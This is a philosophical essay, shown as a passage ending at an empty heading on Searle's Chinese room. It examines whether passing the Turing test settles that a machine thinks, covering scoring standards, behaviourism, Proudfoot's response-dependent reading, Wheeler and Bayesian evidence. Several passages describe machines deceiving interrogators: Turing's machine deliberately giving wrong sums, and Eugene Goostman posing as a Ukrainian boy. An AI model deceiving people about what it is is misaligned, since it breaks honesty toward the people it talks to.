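# Would passing the Turing test settle whether a machine thinks?

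## Turing's game and what it would mean to settle the question

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a test for machine intelligence. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine tries to pass for the human. Turing offered the test in place of the question "Can machines think?" Philosophers still disagree about what a machine would show by passing it.

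Some philosophers hold that passing would be enough. Others want to know how the machine produces its answers, and Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has edited Turing's papers, proposed adding a condition about this. Doubt may remain even after all the testing. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who wrote about robots in the 1960s, thought that what remained was a decision about our own concepts, and Copeland takes a similar view. Their opponents reply that there may be an answer nobody has found yet.

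### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduced his "imitation game" as a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y, has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. They communicate by typed messages so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices.

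Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He was not quite consistent about who the other player was. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) lists four pairings in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. On the standard reading, which *The Turing Test* (Copeland, 2000) follows, the machine tries to pass for a human being and the other player is a human of either sex.

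Turing illustrated a good performance with an imagined exchange in which an interrogator questions a machine about a sonnet it has written. The sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies, "Yes, but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day." The interrogator then argues that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds one of Christmas, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine doubts that the interrogator is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and Christmas is special. To answer this way, a player has to handle metre, connotation, a Victorian novel and the difference between a typical case and an odd one,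 all within a few lines. Turing likened the exchange to an oral examination that tests whether a student has understood something or only learnt it by rote.

The machine may also deceive the interrogator. In another of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. The interrogator may raise nearly any subject but may not ask for practical demonstrations.

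One lucky conversation would prove little, so Turing imagined several interrogators and a count of how often they identified the players correctly. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described a variant in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, either the machine or a person. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he saw a risk that jurors in this version might answer "machine" every time, without proper thought, for fear of looking foolish.

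A machine passes if questioners mistake it for the human often enough, over enough trials and enough questioners. Each of these thresholds needs a number, and Turing did not set any of them.

### The test and the forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers, with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted how people would come to speak of machines.

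If interrogators are right at most 70 per cent of the time, the machine fools them in at least three games out of ten. An interrogator who guessed by tossing a coin would be wrong in about five. So a machine could meet the forecast even if interrogators still caught it more often than not.

These figures are a prediction about the state of computing around the year 2000, though many people have read them as the rules of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses the difference, because the prediction could be badly wrong and the test still be a good one. Turing was much more cautious about a harder version with no questions barred. On the radio in 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance at it, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

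Anyone who wants to run the test has to decide several things that Turing left open, including how long the questioning should last. The five minutes he mentioned were part of his forecast, and as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, he did not say there had to be a limit. Interrogators might go on until they felt sure.

At least three standards have been proposed for the score a machine needs to pass. The first uses Turing's forecast, so a machine passes by fooling interrogators in 30 per cent of games. The second requires the machine to do better than chance at convincing interrogators that it is the human, which means more than 50 per cent in a game with two hidden players. The third requires the machine to match the success rate of men in Turing's game with a man and a woman. If the men fool the interrogator 40 per cent of the time, the machine must do so too. In that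 case, a machine that fools interrogators in 35 per cent of its games would pass by the first standard and fail by the other two.

The number of games also matters. Suppose a machine fools interrogators in only 20 per cent of games in the long run. In a set of thirty games, it would still have about a one in sixteen chance of fooling them ten or more times, a success rate of at least a third. A similar worry applies to the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose supporters announced that it had passed the Turing test after it fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would fare.

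Finally, the test is harder for a machine to pass if the interrogator is practised or the human opponent is good at seeming human. Gonçalves notes that Turing wanted "average" interrogators who were not experts on machines.

### Why Turing changed the question

Turing began his paper by asking whether machines can think, a question that depends on what "machine" and "think" mean. He argued that if their meanings were taken from common usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he found absurd. He therefore replaced the question with another that was "closely related" to it and that he could put in fairly unambiguous words.

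In the autumn of 1949 Turing took part in two debates on mind and machine at the University of Manchester, which help to explain his impatience. Gonçalves describes them as unstructured. One dictionary definition of the time contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". That definition rules out a thinking machine whatever anyone builds, and one of the Manchester participants quoted it against Turing's proposal.

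Later in the paper Turing calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", a phrase he never explains. He probably meant that the question, as people were then asking it, had no agreed meaning and so no agreed method for answering it; his game supplied a method. He can hardly have thought the words were gibberish, because on the previous page he concedes that "we cannot altogether abandon" the original question, since people will disagree about whether the new one is a proper substitute. He also gives nearly half the paper to objections against thinking machines.

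"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" contains no argument that the question of whether a machine can succeed at the game has the same answer as the question of whether it can think. Turing spoke of the game as replacing the old question, but he also called it "our criterion for 'thinking'", which suggests that a machine's success would bear on the old question. In the 1952 discussion he conceded that the two questions were different and said only that his was near enough for the purpose. A machine's success may therefore not be enough for somebody who still wants to know whether it thinks.

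### Thinking, consciousness and human likeness

Turing did not separate thinking from intelligence. His title uses the word "intelligence" and his opening question uses "think", but his argument does not depend on any difference between them.

It is harder to say how consciousness bears on the question. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as feeling pain or enjoying a joke. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man, and nobody wants to live by that rule. He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but denied that we had to solve it before we could answer the question about thinking. On his view, at least,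 we can ask whether a machine reasons or understands a remark without settling whether it feels anything.

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, treats "consciousness" as philosophers' shorthand for feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits together. For him, asking whether a robot could be conscious therefore includes asking whether it could think.

The game directly measures how humanlike a machine is, and a thinking machine might not be very humanlike. Turing himself noted that a man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, yet we do not conclude that he cannot think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that we need not worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway. That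 is a fair answer for machines that pass, but it doesn't help us judge one that fails, and a machine might fail for creditable reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so admits that it is a machine when the interrogator asks.

### Three senses of "settle"

Suppose a machine passes the Turing test, by whatever standard we choose. Whether this settles that it thinks depends on what we mean by "settle".

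Passing the Turing test might define thinking, in the same way that "unmarried man of marriageable age" defines "bachelor". It would then be impossible to pass without thinking or to think without passing, just as it is impossible for a bachelor to have a wife.

A weaker claim is that passing guarantees thinking. Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, gives the example of spontaneous breathing, which guarantees that someone is alive even though people can be alive without it. If passing guarantees thinking in the logical sense that matters here, some thinkers may still be unable to pass, but not even an imaginary machine could pass without thinking.

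Passing the test might instead be evidence of thinking. A wet pavement is often very good evidence of rain, though someone may have used a hose. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a thinking machine is to pass than an unthinking one, so passing many long games against skilled interrogators is stronger evidence than passing one short game against a beginner. New information can also undermine the evidence, for instance if we learn that a person was controlling the machine remotely.

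These claims are open to different objections. An honest machine that always admits to being a machine is a counterexample to the definition, provided that it thinks, but not to the claim that passing guarantees thinking. An unthinking machine that passes would refute both, even if it were only imaginary, because a definition and a logical guarantee cover every case we can coherently imagine. Imaginary cases don't refute the claim that passing is evidence of thinking. To undermine that claim, a critic has to give some reason to expect that unthinking machines really will pass.

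Turing probably did not intend the test as a definition of thinking, although many commentators have said he did. He told his radio audience in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and he had already conceded that a thinking machine might play the game badly. Copeland reads him as claiming only that anything that passes the test in the actual world thinks. This is weaker than a logical guarantee, and anyone who accepts the claim needs evidence about what the actual world contains.

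### Decision and discovery

If passing the test neither defines thinking nor guarantees it, a machine could pass and still leave us in doubt. That doubt could be about two quite different things.

A *question of discovery* has an answer before we give it, and inquiry might find that answer. For example, we can find out whether there is any milk left by looking in the fridge. A *question of decision* has no answer until we choose how to use the words, because the facts and the present meaning of the words do not supply one. Suppose a café takes a pound off every sandwich, and a customer brings a chicken wrap to the till. Everyone can see what the wrap is made of, but the manager still has to decide whether it counts as a sandwich. Her decision need not be arbitrary, because she may have good reasons for it, such as what the customers expect or what the discount was for.

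These questions involve two kinds of indeterminacy. *Epistemic indeterminacy* means that we cannot tell which answer is right from what we now know, though one of them may be right. For example, if the pavement is dry by morning and nobody in the house was awake, we cannot tell whether it rained in the street last night, but it either did or didn't, and a neighbour may know. *Semantic indeterminacy* means that the meaning of the words, together with all the facts, fixes no answer. If a man's hair is thinning, we could count every hair on his head and the meaning of "bald" would still not settle whether he is bald.

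If the meaning of "think" doesn't settle whether the word applies to a machine (semantic indeterminacy), we have to decide whether to apply it. If we only lack a way to tell whether a machine thinks (epistemic indeterminacy), there may still be a fact to find out. But the question could be grammatical and still have no hidden answer.

Doubt about the facts and doubt about how to apply a word can be hard to tell apart, since sensible people hesitate and disagree in both cases. One way to separate them is to ask whether the doubt would remain if all the relevant facts were known. A report from the neighbour removes the doubt about the rain, but knowing more about the wrap would not help the manager. With a machine that passes the test, it is hard to say when all the relevant facts are known. Two people might have every transcript and a complete account of the machine's workings and still disagree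 about whether it thinks. One says they know everything about the machine and are now arguing over a word, while the other says they do not yet know what thinking is.

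## The view that passing the test is enough

Some philosophers would tell the two people arguing over the transcripts that the machine thinks, since it passed the test. They give three different reasons. Behaviourists hold that to think is to behave as thinkers do. Others say it is only fair to judge the machine as we judge other people, whom we credit with thought based on what they say and do. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds a third reason in Turing's own writings, the idea that a thing's intelligence depends partly on how we respond to it.

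### Thinking as behaviour

Behaviourism is the doctrine that being in a mental state consists of behaving in certain ways, or being disposed to. The ability to speak French is a good analogy. Anyone who can converse competently in French on any subject can speak French, and it would be odd to ask whether she really can.

The most careful statement of the view comes from an opponent, the American philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts with a crude version and repairs it in stages. The crude version is an operational definition, which defines a thing by the procedure for measuring it. Under this definition, to be intelligent is to pass the Turing test if someone gives it to you. This makes the test infallible by definition. A machine that passed by luck would be intelligent, and nobody could ask whether a machine had failed for some irrelevant reason. The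 behaviourist therefore does better to define intelligence as the disposition to pass, so that a single result is only evidence of it.

That still relies on a human judge, who may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or accept a mindless one. Block therefore removed the judge and defined intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those no questioner happens to think of. Finally, he replaced "disposition" with "capacity", because an intelligent being may be paralysed or have reasons to play dumb.

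This version survives an objection that has defeated behaviourism about pain. Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never have any inclination to wince or complain, and we can also imagine actors who writhe convincingly and feel nothing. So pain is different from pain behaviour. But Block saw that intelligence seems different from pain. To pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever anybody says to you, you would apparently need to be intelligent, just as you would need to be fluent in French to pretend perfectly to be fluent. Block eventually rejected even this version, because he thought that an imaginary machine using a lookup table could produce sensible replies without any intelligence.

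### Was Turing a behaviourist?

In a later paper, Block described Turing's proposal as "an especially influential behaviorist definition of intelligence". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges similarly called the test "an operational definition" of thinking, as quoted in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020). That paper traces the behaviourist reading back to Wolfe Mays, a Manchester colleague of Turing's, in 1952.

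This view has some support. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a radio discussion of the test, the mathematician Max Newman assumed that nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing did not object.

In the same discussion, however, Turing declined to define thinking, and added, "I don't really see that we need to agree on a definition at all." He joked that if he had to say something, it would be that thinking was a sort of buzzing inside his head, which is not behaviour. He also preferred not to call his test a test of whether a machine thinks, since that would beg the question, and suggested calling the machines that passed "Grade A" machines. A year earlier, in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he had described the problem as how to programme a machine to imitate a brain, or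 "more briefly, if less accurately, to think". A strict behaviourist would not consider the shorter description less accurate. Copeland, commenting on that talk, nevertheless takes Turing to have held that a machine which imitates the brain's intellectual behaviour can properly be described as thinking.

These remarks are strong evidence against the idea that Turing was defining thinking, but much weaker evidence against the more modest behaviourist claim that the right behaviour is sufficient for thinking. Block conceded that Turing was willing to settle for that claim.

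Proudfoot also argues that the design of the game is hard to explain if Turing cared about the machine's behaviour. Turing could have set the machine a series of tasks, but instead he scored the interrogator's mistakes and included deception and a human contestant. I think a behaviourist can answer this. Block says the judge saves Turing from having to specify which behaviour counts. A biscuit company may be unable to write down what makes a biscuit taste of butter, but it can still ask a panel to tell its new biscuit from a butter one. The panel's mistakes then measure how buttery the new biscuit tastes, and the butter biscuit is there for comparison. A behaviourist would find it harder to explain away what Turing wrote in 1948 about intelligence and the observer.

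### The same standard for machines and people

The appeal to fairness does not need a theory of what thinking is. It grew out of Turing's reply to Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from real feeling. Turing observed that if each of us could be sure only of our own thoughts, A would be liable to believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believed the reverse. Instead of arguing about this for ever, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to apply this convention to a machine that could defend its sonnet under questioning, or at least to stop calling its performance "an easy contrivance", which better describes a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

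Writing in IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot takes the main message of the 1952 broadcast to be that we should judge whether computers think by the same standard we use for people. We agree that our neighbours think without examining their brains.

The word "polite" may suggest that we credit each other with thought out of good manners, in which case the argument would show only that leaving the machine out is rude. A stronger version starts from the claim that we *know* other people think, and know it from what they say and do. If so, the same words and actions should give us the same knowledge about a machine, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way. Turing thought many of the differences were irrelevant. He said on the radio that nobody is interested in the fact that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the test to orchestra auditions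 in which players sit behind a screen so that the judges attend only to the music.

Putting a person and a machine behind a screen does not so easily remove one difference between them, which is that we already have strong evidence that other people think. I assume that the stranger next to me on the bus thinks before she has said a word, because she is a human being like me and I know that I think. Her conversation adds to that evidence, whereas a machine's conversation has to provide all of it. We can therefore apply one standard to both and still ask the machine for more talk, just as a bank with a single lending rule asks more questions of a customer with no credit history.

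But thinking can't require likeness to us. Block imagines that we meet Martians, learn their language, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish their articles in our journals. Psychologists then find that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that thinking requires a human brain. But we would have years of trade and scholarship as evidence of the Martians' intelligence, and perhaps only an afternoon of typed messages from a machine that had passed a Turing test.

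### Dennett's defence of the test

Dennett's answer is that an afternoon may be plenty if the questioner can raise any subject, follow up any answer and go back to something said an hour before. To cope with that, a player needs to know a great deal about the world and be able to use the right piece of that knowledge at once. Dennett argued that nothing without thought would manage this in practice. He called the test a "conversation-stopper", which Turing had offered in a spirit of "put up or shut up" and which should satisfy even a stern sceptic.

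The idea that conversation is this demanding is much older than computers. Descartes thought that no machine could arrange words to give a meaningful answer to whatever was said in its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he would also have agreed that only thinking things can do this, and so would have accepted the Turing test as a good test of his view that no machine thinks. Dennett agreed with Descartes about how hard such a test is, but did not share his confidence that machines would fail it.

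In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", Dennett used a comparison to explain why such a short test could show so much. Suppose we call a city great if, on a random day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these will nearly always offer thousands of other things, though these four are not what makes it great. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians and chefs and renting a Rembrandt, but hardly any town would go to the trouble, so the quick test is a good one.

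The Turing test is harder to cheat than the test for cities in one respect, because the questioner makes up the questions on the spot and the machine's builders can't prepare the answers in advance. But it is easier to distrust, because people do try to cheat it. Competitions have offered prizes to programs that pass for human, which gives programmers a reason to work on the appearance. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), Dennett acknowledged that such contests had put the test, meant as a conversation-stopper, to a use Turing never intended. But he thought Turing would have been delighted, since the contests had taught people something about what machines can do.

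Dennett's claim is about what would happen in practice, and it depends on the questioners being hard to fool.

### Questioners who are easily fooled

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. As Block describes it, ELIZA looked for key words in what the user typed and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so it would answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about what else came to mind when the user thought of her father. It also turned "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", so it could reply to "You don't agree with me" by asking why the user thought it did not agree with her. When it found no key word, it could return to something the user had said earlier about, say, her boyfriend. One version takes about two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she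 could talk to the program in private.

Block concluded that a more complicated program, just as mindless, might fool almost anyone. A behaviourist can avoid this objection by adopting Block's repaired definition, which requires sensible replies and does not mention a judge. But she then has to say what makes a reply sensible without relying on the idea of an intelligent reply, and Block doubted that she could. She is also no longer defending the Turing test, which uses a judge.

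ELIZA is a harder case for the appeal to fairness, because that appeal takes our ordinary way of crediting people with thought as the standard, and we ordinarily give that credit very readily. Ball reports in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* that nearly all the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper agreed that the test had never meant much, because people attribute minds to things with very little prompting. One speaker, the computer scientist Alan Kay, pointed out that a marionette's gestures move us even while we know it is made of wood. A defender of fairness can reply that we can be moved by a puppet without believing that it thinks. She wants to judge machines by the standard we apply to people when we are careful, for instance when an examiner suspects that a student has learnt the answers by rote.

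Dennett's argument is also stronger when the questioners are careful. Block himself says that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly unsubtle questioning exposed every program entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, in the last years of the twentieth century. The early successes at fooling people came in short chats with trusting users, not under the careful questioning Dennett had in mind.

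Proudfoot thinks that the three-player game gives some protection even with ordinary questioners. They face a human and a machine side by side, so over many games any tendency to see minds everywhere should help both players equally. Questioners also hate being duped, and the judges in early Loebner competitions were so suspicious that they would rather mistake a person for a machine than a machine for a person. But a questioner who finds both players perfectly human can only guess, and he will guess wrong often enough for the machine to meet Turing's forecast.

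A defender of the test must therefore say how skilled the questioner has to be and how long the questioning may last. She can't just require a questioner whom only thinking things could fool, because then whatever passed would think by definition, and we couldn't tell whether a given test was a good one.

### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Gullible questioners are a problem for the test because they seem to misjudge whether a machine thinks. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, though, there may be no fact about whether it thinks that is independent of how people like them respond.

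A concept is *response-dependent* if whether it applies to a thing depends partly on how suitable observers respond to that thing in suitable conditions. Many philosophers hold that colour concepts are like this. On their view, a postbox is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in ordinary daylight. The light reflected by the paint helps explain why the postbox looks red, but does not make it red without the observers.

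Proudfoot's main evidence is a report that Turing wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that the extent to which we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's own properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one man might find an object intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

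Proudfoot points out in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that the report next describes the earliest version of the imitation game, which uses chess. Two rather poor players, A and C, sit in separate rooms, and a third man, B, operates a "paper machine", working out its moves by following written rules. C plays against either A or the paper machine, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said that he had done an experiment of this kind. Elsewhere in the report he wrote that playing such a machine feels like being up against "something alive".

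If intelligence is an emotional concept in this sense, fooling interrogators is part of what it takes for a machine to count as thinking. That would help explain why Turing's 1950 paper could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about whether interrogators would be fooled. His 1952 broadcast also fits this view. He said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking.

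Proudfoot draws a criterion from these three texts. Under it, a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in a game with no restriction on subject, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator (not an expert on machines). It appears intelligent if it fools interrogators at least as often as the man does in the game between a man and a woman. The phrase "in the actual world" excludes machines that nobody could build, such as the lookup-table machine. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a machine that fails may still think.

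Once we have fixed the observers and the conditions, we discover the result rather than choose it. We can't make a machine intelligent by deciding that it is, and the interrogators may surprise us. But there is no further fact about the machine's intelligence, beyond their responses, for more evidence to reveal. Proudfoot accepts this and says there is no "observer-independent" fact about whether a thing is intelligent.

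We do have a choice about which observers and conditions to use. Suppose a machine fools average interrogators for ten minutes, but they always catch it within the hour. Proudfoot's criterion does not specify which length of game counts, and the interrogators' responses don't settle this either. We have long checked colours in daylight, but we have no such custom for interviewing machines. Block thought it silly to tie the nature of thought so closely to human judgement, which varies with how suspicious people are and how much they know about computers. If the public became more wary, a machine that met the criterion one year might not meet it the next, even though the machine had not changed. Proudfoot could tie the criterion to the average interrogators of a particular date, but she would need a reason for choosing that date.

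### Proudfoot's critics

Other readers doubt that Turing meant anything like this. The philosopher Peter Millican reads "emotional" in its everyday sense and takes Turing to be warning against prejudice in our judgements about machines. Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word in several ways. Turing dismissed some objections to thinking machines as "purely emotional", but he also applied the word to the pleasure and pain signals he hoped to use to train machines. Neither use shows that he thought every judgement of intelligence was biased. And if imagining intelligence in a machine were simply a mistake, it would be strange to design a game that the machine wins by getting people to make that mistake.

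Gonçalves objects that a subjective criterion would be useless to someone who wanted to build an intelligent machine, and would encourage engineers to build machines that deceive instead. Proudfoot answers that a judgement can depend on human responses and still be free of personal bias. In the game, the players are hidden and questioned in parallel to prevent this bias. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it does little to address the worry about deception. The program Eugene Goostman was presented as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for not knowing things. A judge might take such a program for a boy without being impressed by its intelligence, but Proudfoot's criterion would still count it as appearing intelligent because it was taken for a human.

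Shlomo Danziger gives the observers a larger role than Proudfoot does. He argues that Turing's concern was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent, and that the game would merely help bring this about. Proudfoot points to Turing's scorn for settling the question by Gallup poll. She adds that he expected people to say that whatever a machine had managed to do wasn't thinking.

All these readers may be taking Turing too seriously. Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said the paper was meant less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". Proudfoot replies that the crucial remarks come from the 1948 report, which Turing wrote for the laboratory's executive committee and not for the public. I find this persuasive evidence that Turing meant what he said about our state of mind and training. But he was discussing when we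 *regard* something as intelligent, and Proudfoot needs a claim about when something *is* intelligent.

### Wheeler's alternative

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees with her that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but distinguishes two ways in which a concept can be so. On the *transparency model*, having the property just is producing the right response in the right observers. Red may be like this. On the *reference-fixing model*, our responses only pick out a kind of thing, and what belongs to that kind depends on its underlying nature. People first picked out water by its look, feel and taste, but being H<sub>2</sub>O is what makes something water. A liquid that looked and tasted the same could turn out not to be water, as fool's gold turned out not to be gold.

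Proudfoot declines to choose between the two models on Turing's behalf. Wheeler argues that she is committed to the first because she denies that a machine's inner computation could be evidence of its intelligence. Wheeler also argues that Turing is better off with the second model, on which the average interrogator's verdict picks out a kind of computation, and anything that carries out that kind of computation is intelligent.

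One of Wheeler's arguments concerns an expert who understands a program too well to credit it with thought. Turing evidently believed such an expert could be mistaken. On the transparency model, she seems to be wrong only because she disagrees with people who know less than she does, which is hard to accept. On the reference-fixing model, she is instead wrong about whether the program carries out the right kind of computation.

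Wheeler also worries that the transparency model is circular, because it explains intelligence in terms of an interrogator's judgements, which are themselves exercises of intelligence. Explaining red in terms of sensations of red avoids this problem because the sensations are not themselves red. He claims only that circularity is a threat, and it may not be a serious one. In the game, we count how often interrogators mistake the machine for the human, and we can do this without first knowing what intelligence is.

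The 1948 report gives some support to the reference-fixing model as a reading of Turing, because it gives the properties of the object as much weight as our state of mind. The remark about donkey-work counts against that reading. If intelligence were a kind of computation, seeing the computation at work ought to be the best way to confirm that a machine was intelligent, but Turing said that seeing it makes us stop regarding the thing as thinking.

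Passing the test is enough only on the transparency model, whichever model Turing would have chosen. On Wheeler's account, we may properly call a machine intelligent when it passes, then withdraw the word if we look inside and find the wrong kind of computation. He counts this as an advantage because it answers people who would refuse to call such a machine intelligent. But the interrogators' verdict is then provisional, and we still have to discover whether the machine really thinks.

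## The view that passing is evidence and no more

The American philosopher James Moor treated the interrogators' verdict as provisional before Wheeler did. Since 1976 he had defended the simpler view that passing the Turing test is good evidence that a machine thinks but, like most evidence, can mislead us.

### Moor's inductive reading

Moor called the Turing test an inductive test. An inductive inference goes beyond what we have observed, as when a doctor sees a rash and concludes that the patient has measles. Moor wrote, in a passage that Proudfoot quotes, that if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent". He thought that passing would support a hypothesis about the machine's inner information processes.

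The conclusion that a machine thinks because it passed is *defeasible*, meaning we can be right to draw it and later have to give it up. In Moor's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, we learn that a person was controlling the machine remotely. A machine might also do brilliantly in one game and badly in the next ten, and on Moor's reading the later games are evidence too.

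*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes a tension that Moor's view helps with. Most philosophers believe that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, yet if a machine really did pass a full test, refusing to call it intelligent would seem like nothing but "orneriness". On Moor's view these do not conflict, because passing can be good evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it, just as a juror can convict on fingerprints while admitting that someone could have planted them.

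Proudfoot objects that Turing was interested in what intelligence is, and not only in how to detect it. On Moor's reading, she says, we learn only that intelligence is some property that success in the game indicates. This may be a serious objection to Moor's reading of Turing, given what Turing wrote in 1948 about our state of mind and training. It is a weaker objection to Moor's view taken on its own, because a good test, such as a pregnancy test, need not explain what it detects.

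But we know what pregnancy is without relying on a pregnancy test, and the manufacturer can check the test against what happens over the following months. We can't check the Turing test this way, because we have no agreed account of thinking and no later event reveals which machines were thinking. Moor's view therefore depends partly on a theory of what thinking is, even if the test does not have to supply one.

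Proudfoot also has a more radical objection. On her response-dependent view, there is no observer-independent fact for a pass to be evidence of. The objection depends on that view, and even someone who accepts the view can keep a little of Moor's, since the responses of a few interrogators are still evidence of how average interrogators would respond.

### How much a pass should change our minds

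Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, lets us quantify this evidence. Suppose that before the test we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine thinks. Suppose too that thinking machines pass half the time and others pass 5 per cent of the time.

Now imagine a thousand machines that fit these figures. A hundred of them think, and 50 of those pass. The other 900 don't think, and 45 of those pass. So 95 machines pass, of which 50 think, and the probability that a machine thinks, given that it has passed, is about 53 per cent:

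(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.53

A pass is much weaker evidence if the questioners are easier to fool. Suppose that unthinking machines pass 40 per cent of the time. Then 360 of the 900 unthinking machines pass, along with the same 50 thinking ones, and the probability that a machine that passes can think is 50 ÷ 410, or about 12 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent we started with.

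If thinking machines do equally well in two versions of the test, passing is weaker evidence in the version that unthinking machines pass more often. How often they pass depends heavily on who asks the questions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's terms "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" for two ways of giving the test. In a friendly conversation, an ordinary user chats with the machine and may not care whether it is human. In aggressive probing, an expert runs a careful experiment to look for abilities that the machine might lack. For illustration, unthinking machines might pass 40 per cent of the time in friendly conversation and 5 per cent of the time under aggressive probing.

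Failing the test is weak evidence that a machine doesn't think. With the original figures, 50 thinking machines and 855 unthinking ones fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a machine thinks from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. This fits Turing's view that a thinking machine might play the game badly.

Repeating the test can strengthen the evidence considerably. If a machine passes twice and the results are independent, the original figures give a probability of about 92 per cent that it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses repetition to answer Selmer Bringsjord, who objected that an unthinking machine might pass by luck. With enough long games against different skilled players, the chance of a lucky pass becomes as small as we like.

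Repeating the test gives much poorer protection against tricks. Suppose a program passes using Eugene Goostman's trick of posing as a foreign child. If the trick works on most judges, the program will probably pass again, and the second pass adds little evidence to the first. We need different questions or better questioners to expose the trick.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins by giving the machine a 1 per cent chance of thinking should reach only about 9 per cent after the same pass that took us to 53 per cent. Someone who is certain that no machine can think will stay at zero whatever the result. Two people can therefore agree about how good the test is and still disagree about whether a machine that has passed it thinks.

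All these numbers are illustrative. To measure how often unthinking machines pass, we would first need to know which machines don't think. We can start by counting how often programs like ELIZA fool people, since almost everybody agrees that ELIZA doesn't think. But even if simple programs rarely pass, we can't infer how often a very sophisticated program would pass without thinking.

The calculation also assumes that the machine either thinks or doesn't. Otherwise, a 53 per cent probability that it thinks would make no sense. A café manager who knows exactly what is in a chicken wrap can't sensibly say it is 53 per cent likely to be a sandwich, because there is no further fact for her to be unsure of. If the question about the machine is like hers, Bayes' rule can't answer it.

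### Searle's Chinese room

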